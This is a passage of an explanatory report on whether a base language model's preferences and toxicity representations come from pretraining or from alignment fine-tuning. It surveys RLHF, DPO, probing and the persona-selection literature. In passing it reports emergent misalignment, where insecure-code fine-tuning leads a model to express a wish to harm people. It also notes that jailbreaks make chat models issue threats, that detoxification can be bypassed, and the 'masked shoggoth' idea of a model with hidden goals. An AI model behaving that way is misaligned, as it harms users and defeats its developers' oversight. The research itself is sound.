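# Preferences and toxicity representations in language models before alignment fine-tuning

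## What a base model is and how its preferences and representations are measured

A base model is a large language model that has only been trained to predict text. Developers make one by adjusting a neural network until it is good at guessing what comes next in a very large body of writing, much of it from the web. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude start out as base models. A second, much shorter stage of training, called alignment fine-tuning ("fine-tuning" for short), turns them into chat models, which answer questions, follow instructions and turn down some requests.

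Chat models tend to avoid toxic language (insults, slurs, threats), and when someone asks them to choose between outcomes, their choices often follow a pattern. Before fine-tuning begins, the network has already processed an enormous quantity of human abuse, praise, argument and apology. This text probably had some effect on it, so fine-tuning may not be the only source of these traits. Researchers have therefore looked for values, or precursors of values, in base models, which have been pretrained but not fine-tuned. Their findings are evidence about whether fine-tuning puts values into a model or acts on something that pretraining already produced.

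### The two stages of training

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Pretraining adjusts the network's weights to reduce a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The procedure does not depend on whether the text is true, kind or useful, so if the next word is a slur, training rewards the model for predicting it. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, called this objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token of a webpage differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

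The researchers turned OpenAI's base model GPT-3 into an early chat model, InstructGPT, in three steps that most training recipes still follow in outline. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 on these examples, which covered some 13,000 prompts. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but on different text, so a helpful reply becomes the likely continuation of a question.

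Next, contractors ranked between four and nine candidate responses to each of some 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, r. For each pair of responses its loss is

−log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A gap of 2 in favour of one response amounts to a prediction that a labeller would pick it 88% of the time. In the last step the model writes whole responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the supervised model. Ranking, scoring and reinforcement together are RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback.

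The scores reflect a rather narrow set of preferences. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they aligned GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a particular group of people, mostly their labellers and researchers. The labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) treat a reward model as a target for optimisation and warn against taking it for an accurate picture of human values.

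A newer method, direct preference optimisation or DPO, does without the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can train directly on pairs of texts, one preferred (y₊) and one rejected (y₋), by comparing the model in training, π, with a frozen copy of where it started, π_ref:

loss = −log σ( β log[π(y₊)/π_ref(y₊)] − β log[π(y₋)/π_ref(y₋)] )

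The constant β sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to its starting point. If β is 0.1 and training has made the preferred text twice as likely as before and the rejected text half as likely, the quantity in brackets is 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.63. Each update raises the likelihood of preferred texts and lowers that of rejected ones, and the pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order have the most influence on the update.

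Pretraining rewards likely text, supervised fine-tuning rewards text that resembles the demonstrations, and RLHF and DPO reward whole responses for being better than an alternative. Developers now often add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). These later stages have usually used little computing compared with pretraining. The full InstructGPT run took 60 petaflop/s-days, against 3,640 for GPT-3, though Lambert reports that their share is growing fast.

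Lambert also demonstrates the difference in behaviour by giving two models of the same size the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model, continued "George W. Bush, the governor of Florida in 2006 was Jeb Bush", then moved on to John McCain, an executive order, internet gambling law and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model, replied with two sentences naming Bush and giving his dates in office. Both outputs identify the president, but only the chat model responded as if the prompt were a question.

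Instructions can go further astray than that. When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more writing prompts. That is a perfectly good continuation, since writing prompts often come in lists. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, explained the habit in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022): GPT-3 is guessing at a pattern as "if this was text on a random webpage". Anyone who wants to ask a base model what it prefers has to deal with this first. (The line between the two kinds of model has also blurred, because pretraining data can now include chatbot transcripts.)

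### Where a transformer keeps things

The language models in this report are all transformers, which are stacks of layers. The model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers (1,024 of them in GPT-2 medium, a small base model from OpenAI). Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. What one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. At the end, the model takes the dot product of the final vector with a vector for each token in the vocabulary. The larger the result, the more likely that token is to come next.

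Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention carries information between token positions, for instance from a name to a later "she". The MLP processes each position separately, and most of what researchers have learned about toxicity in base models concerns the MLP.

In GPT-2 medium each of the 24 MLPs contains 4,096 pairs of vectors. One member of each pair is a key vector, k, and the other a value vector, v. The MLP takes the dot product of the residual stream x with every key. This number is large and positive when the two point the same way, near zero when they are unrelated, and negative when they point in opposite directions. An activation function turns each of these matches into a coefficient, the coefficient scales the corresponding value vector, and the sum of all 4,096 scaled value vectors goes into the residual stream:

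MLP(x) = Σᵢ GELU(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

The terms come from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), which conjectured that each key detects a pattern in the input and that its value vector represents the tokens that tend to follow that pattern. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still starts from the same formula.

GPT-2's activation function is GELU, which *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016) defines as z × Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below z. If a key's match with the residual stream is 2, Φ(2) is 0.977, and the value vector enters the sum multiplied by about 1.95. If the match is −0.5, Φ(−0.5) is 0.309, and the coefficient is about −0.15. A weak mismatch therefore adds a small, reversed copy of the value vector. A strong mismatch adds almost nothing,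 since the coefficient at −3 is only −0.004. Every layer has thousands of these small reversed contributions, and together they matter a good deal for how DPO changes a model.

Researchers can also calculate a value vector's direct effect on the output, which leaves out anything later layers do in response. If the value vector's dot product with a word's vector is 0.5, a coefficient of 1.95 multiplies that word's weight in the next-token distribution by about 2.7, while a coefficient of −0.15 multiplies it by about 0.93. Ranking the whole vocabulary by this dot product gives a list of the words the value vector promotes, which often has an obvious theme.

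### Probes and steering

A linear probe tests whether a model's internal activations contain particular information. The researcher runs many labelled texts through the model, records the residual stream, and fits a linear classifier to predict the labels from it. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, did this on GPT-2 medium with online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. They averaged the last layer's residual stream over each comment, trained the probe on 90% of the comments and tested it on the rest. The probe's weights form a vector of the same length as the residual stream, so they also give a direction along which the probe scores texts as more or less toxic.

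A probe's accuracy can mislead. If nine in ten comments are harmless, a classifier that always answers "harmless" is right 90% of the time. A more serious problem is that the researcher adds the probe, which isn't part of the model. It can pick up information that later layers never use, because whatever a layer writes into the residual stream persists by default.

Steering tests whether a direction affects what the model writes. The researcher adds or subtracts some multiple of the direction from the residual stream while the model generates text. If subtracting a "toxicity" direction makes the text less toxic, the direction affects the output. However, a large enough change in any direction also makes the text incoherent, and incoherent text is rarely toxic. Lee and colleagues therefore also tracked perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, in this case from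 Wikipedia. They chose the size of the subtraction so that perplexity stayed close to that of a version of GPT-2 they had fine-tuned with DPO.

Even a clean steering result shows only that pushing the model's activations along a direction changes the output. We still have to infer that the model relies on that direction without steering. This inference is much safer when the direction is one of the model's own value vectors than when it exists only as the weights of a probe.

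### Choices and continuations

Behavioural evidence comes from a model's outputs rather than its internals. Here, saying that a language model has a "preference" means only that its outputs regularly favour one option over another. The concept is disputed even for people. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick note that some behavioural economists have argued that preferences do not exist as such, and that the term is a tool for capturing dispositions, norms and duties indirectly.

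Researchers usually measure a model's preferences with forced choices. They describe two outcomes, label them A and B, and require the model to pick one. Careful researchers ask each question again with the options swapped, because a model may favor whichever option is labeled A. After a few thousand pairs, they can look for cycles (X over Y, Y over Z, Z over X) and fit a scale of utilities to the choices, often with a Thurstonian model, which allows each utility some random spread. Because the model has to answer whether or not it has a preference, a single choice is very weak evidence, and researchers have to look at the pattern across many choices.

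Forced-choice questions, which suit chat models, work badly on base models. In one example from Ouyang and colleagues, GPT-3 responded to a question about a piece of code by writing four multiple-choice options without picking one, though it answered the same question about half the time. The alternative is to measure the model's probabilities directly, without asking a question. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) gives base models openings such as "My favorite animal is the", measures the probability that a particular animal is the next word, and averages over many wordings. It also uses control prompts, because an animal's name may have become more likely in every context, not just after talk of favourites.

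A base model that puts a high probability on "dog" after that opening may only be predicting, correctly, that people who write such sentences tend to like dogs, because "my" refers to whoever seems to be writing the text. Rewording the prompt does not remove this limitation of the method.

### Four claims to keep apart

People discussing values in base models can easily conflate four claims: that a model can distinguish toxic text from other text, that it uses this distinction when it generates text, that it ranks outcomes consistently, and that it disfavours toxicity.

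An accurate probe shows that a model's representations distinguish toxic text from other text. This is expected, because the text that follows an insult on a web forum differs from the text that follows a recipe, and a model that predicts both well must represent the difference somehow. Steering tests whether the model uses the distinction when it generates text.

Coherence means that a model ranks outcomes consistently, whichever outcomes it prefers. A perfectly coherent model could rank cruelty highest. A model that always chose the outcome that comes first alphabetically would also be perfectly coherent, though nobody would credit it with values.

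The remaining claim, that the model disfavours toxicity, is the one people usually care about, and none of the other three implies it. A model needs some representation of toxicity to write a convincing quarrel as much as to avoid one. InstructGPT, a chat model, shows that a model can distinguish toxic from non-toxic text without disfavouring the toxic text. When Ouyang and colleagues told it to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction the advantage disappeared, and when they told it to be toxic, it was much more toxic than GPT-3. Fine-tuning had made the model better at following instructions about toxicity in either direction.

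A base model's low probability on a slur proves little by itself, because slurs are rare in most writing and an accurate predictor will give them low probabilities for that reason alone. To show that the model disfavours toxic text, one would have to find that it gives toxic continuations less probability than the surrounding text warrants.

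## Three views of what alignment fine-tuning does to values

A base model given the start of an online quarrel will often continue it with an insult, while its chat version usually writes something milder or declines. There are broadly three explanations. On the imposition view, base models have no values of their own, and fine-tuning puts values in. On the override view, pretraining forms values or dispositions, and fine-tuning suppresses or works around them but leaves them in place. On the selection view, pretraining supplies concepts and many personas (characters with stable traits that a model can write as), and fine-tuning makes one of these personas the default.

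The three labels are not standard, and sorting researchers under them is an editorial choice. Most of the researchers below wrote about something narrower, such as a training method or a way of talking about chatbots, and their evidence can support a view they have never stated.

### Why a good predictor need not have a ranking

The text a model learns from has a huge number of authors, and they disagree. To predict it well, the model has to infer from the context what sort of person is writing and continue accordingly. A good predictor's output therefore behaves like a weighted sum over kinds of author, a:

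P(next word | context) = Σₐ P(a | context) × P(next word | a, context)

Suppose 60% of people who write "Between a dog and a cat, I'd choose the" continue with "dog". An accurate model gives "dog" a probability of 0.6. If the preceding paragraph describes the writer's three cats, however, the same model puts nearly all its probability on "cat".

A predictor's choices can be cyclic even if every author's preferences are consistent. Suppose a third of authors rank three outcomes X, Y, Z from best to worst, a third rank them Y, Z, X, and a third rank them Z, X, Y. Then two thirds prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X. This is Condorcet's paradox, and a perfect predictor with no information about the author will reproduce all three majorities. No Thurstonian utility model can fit them, because such a model predicts that X usually beats Y only if X has the higher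 average utility. X's average would have to be higher than Y's, Y's higher than Z's, and Z's higher than X's, which is impossible.

This shows that a good predictor need not have a ranking, but a base model may still have one. People agree about a lot, so a predictor's choices can look coherent either way. If nine in ten authors would rather receive a gift than break a leg, the predictor will give the gift a higher probability, and over thousands of such questions its choices will look quite coherent. A better test is whether the ranking stays the same when the context points to an author with different tastes.

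The best-known version of this picture is *Simulators* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer Janus. Janus observed that GPT models "do not seem globally agentic", even though a prompt can get them to behave in goal-directed ways, and proposed the terms "simulator" for the model and "simulacra" for the things it writes about. Similarly, the same law of physics applies to a rock and to a chess player, and the player's goals are not evidence that the law has goals.

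Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, illustrated the idea with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks questions about it, then gives up and asks for the answer. If the user regenerates the last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all the earlier answers just as well, because it never settled on one. Shanahan and his co-authors think character works the same way, in that the model's output at any moment is consistent with many possible speakers and each new line of text narrows the range.

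They conclude that the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own, and that a base model has no "true authentic voice". They are arguing about how best to describe a language model and did not measure any preferences. Their claim that the base model has no preferences supports the imposition view, though the characters do appear to have preferences, which supports the selection view.

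### Values put in by fine-tuning

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a 2026 post from the AI safety research training programme MATS, comes closest to stating the imposition view. It describes base models as capable but "fundamentally incoherent" and calls post-training (the stages after pretraining) "the critical stage that turns them into useful assistants". It defines values as normative considerations that influence an AI's response to a subjective question.

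Someone who holds the imposition view can argue that a value has to influence responses steadily across topics and wordings. Pretraining doesn't reward this steadiness, because it rewards the model for matching whichever author is writing. Chat models do respond fairly steadily, and only fine-tuning separates them from base models, so their values came from fine-tuning. The argument is also supported by the fact that developers choose fine-tuning data with this effect in mind, for instance by including collections of harmful requests and refusals.

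The post doesn't go that far. It ranks the values expressed by the base version of Olmo-3 7B, an open model for which every training stage is available, and it calls the finished assistant a "persona", a term from the literature behind the selection view. Its definition of values also favours fine-tuning, because it requires a value to show up in responses to questions, and a system that tends to continue a question with more questions has little opportunity to show one.

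The last step of the argument is weak, because fine-tuning may be necessary for steady values without supplying their content. If a director tells an improviser to play a nurse for the whole evening, the improviser will behave steadily, but the director will never have mentioned most of what the improviser does.

### Values that fine-tuning leaves underneath

Much of the support for the override view comes from a pattern among chat models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models choose between two described outcomes at a time, drawn from a set of 500. They concluded that value systems have emerged in the models "despite existing control measures", meaning training that adjusts a model's outputs. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that lives in some countries were worth more than lives in others, though the same model may deny this if asked directly. They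 also found that larger models have more similar utilities, and suggest that overlapping pretraining data helps drive this.

One can assemble these findings into an argument for the override view:

1. Chat models from different developers rank outcomes consistently, and the larger the models, the more alike their rankings.
2. The developers fine-tune their models separately but pretrain them on much the same text.
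3. Some of the rankings are ones that no developer would have wanted.
4. So the rankings come from pretraining, and fine-tuning has failed to remove them.

Premise 2 is uncertain because shared fine-tuning could also make models alike. Developers fine-tune towards similar ideals of helpfulness and harmlessness, often with similar methods, and measurements on chat models can't separate the two causes. Premise 3 also has a gap, because an unwanted ranking may be a side effect of fine-tuning. In the MATS post, for example, Olmo-3's responses became less safe after DPO.

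Mazeika and colleagues have not claimed that base models hold these values. They refer to values that models acquire "during training", without specifying a stage, and write that a model's utilities may "neither purely mirror training data nor follow simple rewards". But their practical recommendation resembles the override view. They want developers to change a model's utilities directly, because they think adjusting outputs leaves the underlying preferences unchanged.

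Lee and colleagues compared a model before and after fine-tuning, which this argument lacks. They used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a base model, less toxic, and concluded that capabilities from pretraining were "not removed, but rather bypassed". The value vectors that promote insults had barely changed, and the researchers found a simple way to make the model toxic again. But their conclusion is about capabilities, and a base model's disposition to write an insult depends heavily on the preceding text.

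Jailbreaks are prompts that get a chat model to do what its developers trained it not to do, such as issue threats. Shanahan and colleagues accept that a jailbreak reveals something about the base model, which can produce disagreeable characters because it learned from text that covers good and bad human behaviour. They think it is a mistake to infer an entity with its own agenda behind those characters, although to many people a polite assistant that starts issuing threats can seem to have revealed what it is really like.

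### One character out of many

If characters have preferences and the simulator doesn't, then what matters is which character the model writes. This idea is central to *The Persona Selection Model* by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who all work at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many different characters, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They claim no originality and credit Janus and Shanahan, among others.

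Marks and his co-authors start from the premise that, to predict a story well, a model has to keep track of what its characters want. They gave the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. The model wrote that David put his own ambitions first and gave her a lukewarm reference, a continuation that depends on what each of them wanted. They also argue that the examples used in fine-tuning are the kind of thing a helpful, knowledgeable person might plausibly say. Since the model can already write such a person, adapting that character is an easier way to fit the examples than developing new goals from scratch, and they think training tends to reuse what the model has already learned. They compare this with evolution, which turned the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers.

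A strict version of the idea treats fine-tuning as probabilistic conditioning, in which each training example is evidence about who is speaking. Suppose a model initially assigns a 2% probability to the replies in a dialogue coming from a helpful professional, and each demonstration is 20 times more likely if the speaker is such a professional than if not. By Bayes' rule, one demonstration raises the probability to 29%, two raise it to 89%, and three raise it above 99%. Real demonstrations aren't independent and real training doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly, but the arithmetic shows how a little fine-tuning could change a model's behaviour so much.

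The selection view also accounts for emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code that users didn't request can express a desire to harm people in unrelated conversations. Someone who slips vulnerabilities into other people's code is probably malicious, so on this view the training examples point to a malicious character. When researchers changed the prompts so that users explicitly requested insecure code, the broader misbehaviour no longer appeared, although the code was the same.

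RLHF has a similar interpretation, because of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If training reached its exact optimum, each response y would end up with the probability

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where π_ref is the starting model, r(y) is the reward model's score, and β is the weight of the penalty. Training would only reweight what the starting model could already write. With β at 1, a response that scores 2 points higher than another gains on it by a factor of about 7. With β at 0.001, roughly what Anthropic used in early work, the factor is e²⁰⁰⁰. Developers stop training well before the optimum, but the formula exposes a problem with the word "selection". A language model gives every possible text some tiny probability, so strong enough training could "select" almost anything. At that point it's hard to see how selection differs from imposition.

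### How little fine-tuning it takes

If a few fine-tuning examples are enough to align a model, it probably learned most of what it needed in pretraining. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis" that models learn nearly all their knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches them "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users.

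They tested it by fine-tuning a base model, the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, on 1,000 prompts and responses, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Most of the examples came from question-and-answer forums and a how-to site, and the researchers wrote 200 of the responses themselves. Crowd workers then compared the model's responses with those of commercial chat models on 300 new prompts. They judged its responses at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time. The model could also hold a coherent conversation over several turns, though none of the 1,000 examples was a dialogue.

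Only 13 of the experiment's training prompts were toxic or malevolent, and the researchers answered them with full or partial refusals that gave reasons. The fine-tuned model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It did worse when the malicious intent was only implied. Thirteen examples are too few to define which requests are harmful, so the model must have relied on distinctions it had already learned. However, 30 prompts is a small test, and measuring how much the 13 examples contributed would require fine-tuning the same model without them.

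*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) objects that LIMA mainly tested chatbot style, where cosmetic changes make a large difference. That leaves open whether fine-tuning can also teach a model to reason better or to use new knowledge. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) compares an aligned model with a base model given only the superficial part of what alignment teaches, using tests of mathematics, safety, toxicity and truthfulness. The superficial part accounted for a significant portion of alignment's effect, especially in safety and detoxification, but not all of it.

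Some of this disagreement comes from vague terms. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), critics have taken the hypothesis to mean that a little fine-tuning should bring a model to its best performance on any task it already has the capabilities for, and Zhou and colleagues never defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely enough to settle the matter. The paper redefines the hypothesis using algorithmic information theory, which measures how complex a thing is by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Researchers can then ask how much information must be added to a pretrained model to get a given behaviour, and the question applies to refusals as well as arithmetic.

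The original hypothesis was about knowledge, capabilities and formats. Whether extending it to values is justified depends on whether declining a cruel request is more like adopting a format or acquiring a capability.

### Evidence for and against an inherited character

If fine-tuning selects a character, the chat model should represent that character with concepts it inherited from the base model. Marks and colleagues collect several findings that fit this prediction. Sparse autoencoders break a model's activations into features that each respond to a narrow range of text. Those trained on a base model usually still work on the chat model built from it. In versions of GPT-4o with emergent misalignment, researchers found a "toxic persona" feature that had become more active. Steering with this feature could strengthen or suppress the bad behaviour, and it also responded to quotations from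 morally questionable characters in pretraining documents.

Another group found a direction in chat models, the "Assistant Axis", that represents being an AI assistant. The Assistant lies at one end, close to helpful human professionals. The corresponding base models have the same axis, where it appears to represent those kinds of people. This is good evidence for selection, although part of the axis may come from earlier chat models, since pretraining data now contains a lot of chatbot output. Marks and his co-authors caution that inherited features may be easier to interpret than new ones. If so, researchers would tend to find inheritance even if fine-tuning had changed much else.

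Fine-tuning does add some things. In one study, a little under 1% of the features were specific to the post-trained model, and such features often concern refusal, false information or questions about the model's emotions. Small pretrained models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seem to have learned to solve them from scratch. Reinforcement learning has also produced superhuman players of chess and Go from randomly initialised networks, with no human games to imitate, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't require pretraining. Marks and colleagues expect that as developers scale up post-training, it will have more room to teach new behaviour.

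They also compared a base model's preferences with those of its chat version. They wrote a user message offering two tasks, with a coin flip to decide between them, and let the model write how the coin landed. In one case, heads meant a probability problem about dice, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water supply. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a chat model, continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 prompts like this, it consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred. Its base model typically gave each outcome about 50%.

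The base model's 50 per cent is the right prediction for a fair coin, so its result doesn't rule out preferences that would show up elsewhere. The chat model's result is more surprising because the model was continuing the user's message, not writing as the Assistant. Fine-tuning had introduced a preference that affected text outside the Assistant's turns. Someone who holds the imposition view would expect something like this. Someone who holds the selection view must also assume that the Assistant's traits can carry over into other text.

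Marks and colleagues discuss how far a model might have goals of its own, beyond those of the characters it simulates. On the "operating system" view, at one extreme, the model is neutral and all goals belong to the characters. On the "masked shoggoth" view, at the other extreme and named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, the model itself has alien goals and plays the Assistant for its own reasons. They think the ordinary behaviour of chat models outside dialogues is evidence against strong versions of the shoggoth view. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 received "Please write me a poem about cats" without chat formatting, it treated the line as part of a computer notebook file and completed the file, much as a base model would. They remain unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant character explains.

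### Whose preferences a forced choice measures

The selection view also suggests a different interpretation of the utilities that Mazeika and colleagues found. Several readers of their paper proposed that the preferences belong to the assistant character, or to a typical person whom the model is predicting. One suggested that a model represents the Assistant's preferences from the start, and that forced-choice questions elicit them more cleanly from larger models, while small models produce noise. If so, preferences would become more coherent with scale because larger models play the same character better.

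Another reader replied that linear probes also predict utilities more accurately in larger models, so the change can't only be in how well the models answer questions. This is a fair point, but probes tend to find most kinds of information more easily in larger models. The stronger claim would require probes to improve more on utilities than on other information. The paper's lead author reported in the same discussion that giving a model a different persona changed its values, whereas rewording the questions under the default persona changed them very little. Both results would be expected if the preferences belong to a character, but they are also compatible with the override view, since a person acting a part answers as the part requires.

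### Where the predictions differ

None of these researchers has set out what each view predicts, so the predictions in the table are inferences from their arguments. All three views allow for toxicity representations in base models, so finding them with a probe can't show which view is right.

Under both the imposition and selection views, a base model's choices should change with the implied author. The two views differ mainly on where the content of the finished assistant's values comes from, so differences between base models are a useful test. Marks and colleagues cite a relevant result in which adding descriptions of well-behaved AI to the pretraining data made the later assistant behave better, and adding descriptions of badly behaved AI made it behave worse. This is hard to reconcile with a strict imposition view, but it would fit either of the other two.

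| Point | Imposition view | Override view | Selection view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity representations in base models | Present | Present | Present |
| What fine-tuning does to them | No firm prediction: it may keep, change or replace them | Leaves them intact and keeps the model from acting on them | Keeps them and reuses them to represent the assistant and other characters |
| Refusals before fine-tuning | None, except those learned from chatbot text in the pretraining data | Possible, but rare if fine-tuning is what suppresses harmful dispositions | Some, when the prompt suggests a character who would refuse |
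| Coherent choices in base models | Only where most authors agree, and dependent on the implied author | One ranking that persists across contexts | Coherent within a persona, with different rankings for different personas |
| Survival of differences between base models | No, if both models get the same thorough fine-tuning | Yes, though they may stay hidden until something weakens the fine-tuning | In part, where the fine-tuning examples leave the character's traits open |

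## How base models represent toxicity

All three views of fine-tuning allow for toxicity representations in base models, and there is good evidence that base models have them. The weakest evidence is that larger base models can answer questions about whether a text is toxic. Base models' activations also differ between toxic and non-toxic text, which researchers can check without relying on the model's answers. The strongest evidence comes from experiments in which changing the activations changes what the model writes.

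### Asking the model

Base models handle questions badly. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, got round this by looking at probabilities instead of waiting for an answer. They put a text in quotation marks, added "Question: Does the above text contain a threat?" and "Answer:", and compared how likely the model thought two next words were:

p(threat | text) = P(Yes) / [P(Yes) + P(No)]

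If "Yes" has a probability of 0.03 and "No" has 0.01, the estimate is 0.75, even though the model assigns a total probability of 0.96 to other words.

They called this self-diagnosis and tried it on six attributes, including threats, profanity and toxicity. They described toxicity to the models as "rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language". The labels came from Perspective API, an automatic toxicity detector that most of the experiments below also use. For each attribute, they took 20,000 sentences written by GPT-2, half of them scored by the detector as most likely to have the attribute and half as least likely.

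Larger models were much more accurate. The smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, did no better than chance on any attribute. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion, averaged 72.7% accuracy, and an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 averaged 87.3%. All three are base models, although T5 learned to fill gaps in text rather than to continue it. The researchers avoided earlier releases of T5 because those had already been fine-tuned on other tasks.

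The test sentences came from the two extremes of toxicity, which makes the task easier than judging ordinary text. The labels are also imperfect. On a small sample of texts, human ratings of toxicity correlated with Perspective API's at only 0.65. GPT-2 XL's answers correlated with Perspective API's at 0.64, but this doesn't show that GPT-2 XL is as good as a person, because the samples differ and extreme examples raise correlations.

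The wording of the prompt mattered too. Leaving out the words "Question:" and "Answer:" made nearly every model perform much worse. When the researchers asked about "toxic language" without defining it, the smaller models fell to chance, while the larger ones still did reasonably well. Schick and colleagues inferred that small models don't learn enough about toxicity in pretraining. That conclusion seems too strong, since a model can fail this test just by being bad at answering questions.

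They then used the same knowledge to change what a model writes. Their method, self-debiasing, runs the model twice for each word, once on the text so far and once with an added sentence in front that describes the text as containing, for example, a threat. The method penalizes any word that the added sentence makes more likely. If Δ is the word's normal probability minus its probability with the added sentence, the method multiplies the normal probability by e^(λΔ) whenever Δ is negative, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. For example, if an insult has a probability of 0.10 normally and 0.16 with the added sentence, Δ is −0.06, and with λ at 50 the insult keeps only about 5% of its probability before rescaling.

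On 1,225 prompts that tend to elicit very toxic text from language models, Perspective API classified 61.1% of GPT-2 XL's continuations as toxic. Self-debiasing reduced this to 45.7% with λ = 10 and 29.5% with λ = 100. Perplexity rose from 17.5 to 17.6 at the weaker setting and to 21.4 at the stronger one. Human raters assessed continuations of 100 of the prompts and found about half as many toxic ones as the detector did. They saw a similar drop, from 39.0% to 19.7%, and rated the debiased text as slightly more fluent.

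Banning 403 words gave 44.5%, about as good as the weaker setting of self-debiasing. Self-debiasing needs no word list, labelled examples or changes to the model's weights, so whatever it uses to find toxic words was already in GPT-2 XL.

### Right and wrong as a direction

Toxic language is one kind of behaviour that people disapprove of, and a model might represent disapproval more generally. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, looked for this in BERT-large, a Google model that learned to fill in hidden words in books and Wikipedia articles. They put each of 54 verbs, from "murder" through "go" to "congratulate", into questions such as "Should I …?" and "Is it okay to …?". They averaged the sentence vectors for each verb and used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the verbs differed most.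 A new phrase's moral score is the dot product of its vector with this direction, scaled so that "kill people" gets −1.

The score depends on more than the verb. For example, "killing time" scored 0.4, while "killing people" scored −1.0. Across 117 moral questions, the scores correlated with the yes-or-no answers of 29 participants in Darmstadt (0.78) and 234 people recruited online (0.79). Some results were odd. For instance, "eating meat" scored −0.6, almost as bad as "eating humans" at −0.7, although the online participants overwhelmingly approved of eating meat.

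Finding the direction depended on the choice of verbs. The researchers picked them using earlier work that had already sorted actions into good, bad and neutral. When they drew verbs at random instead, the main direction correlated moderately with people's answers at best, and sometimes not at all. So BERT represents moral approval, but approval isn't the main thing that distinguishes verbs in general. The sentence vectors also came from SBERT, which usually involves further training on pairs of sentences, so part of the structure may come from that training rather than from BERT's pretraining.

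Schramowski and colleagues also used BERT's score to block words as GPT-2 generated text. Under the same sampling settings, the share of toxic prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation fell from 71% to 31%. This shows that moral disapproval and toxicity overlap enough for one to serve as a proxy for the other. It is not evidence about GPT-2, because BERT scored the words. They also said they did not aim to show that language models can "understand" morality.

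In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied models closer to those in use today. They examined seven base models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the chat version of each. They used Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each foundation, they averaged the residual stream at the end of short scenarios about it and subtracted the average for a contrasting set, such as scenarios about other foundations or about breaking non-moral conventions.

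The difference between the two averages gives a direction. Yu and colleagues tested it by running Reddit posts through the models and checking whether posts that people had labelled with a given foundation lay further along its direction than other posts did. This is harder than most tests of probes, because the directions came from tidy invented scenarios and the posts are ordinary online writing. They concluded that the moral structure emerges in pretraining and that fine-tuning selectively rewires it. BERT's moral direction is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of BERT or SBERT.

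### The toxicity probe and the toxic vectors

The most detailed study of toxicity in a base model is still the one by Lee and colleagues on GPT-2 medium. They used 561,808 labelled comments from a Jigsaw dataset to train and test a linear probe, which classified 94% of the held-out comments correctly.

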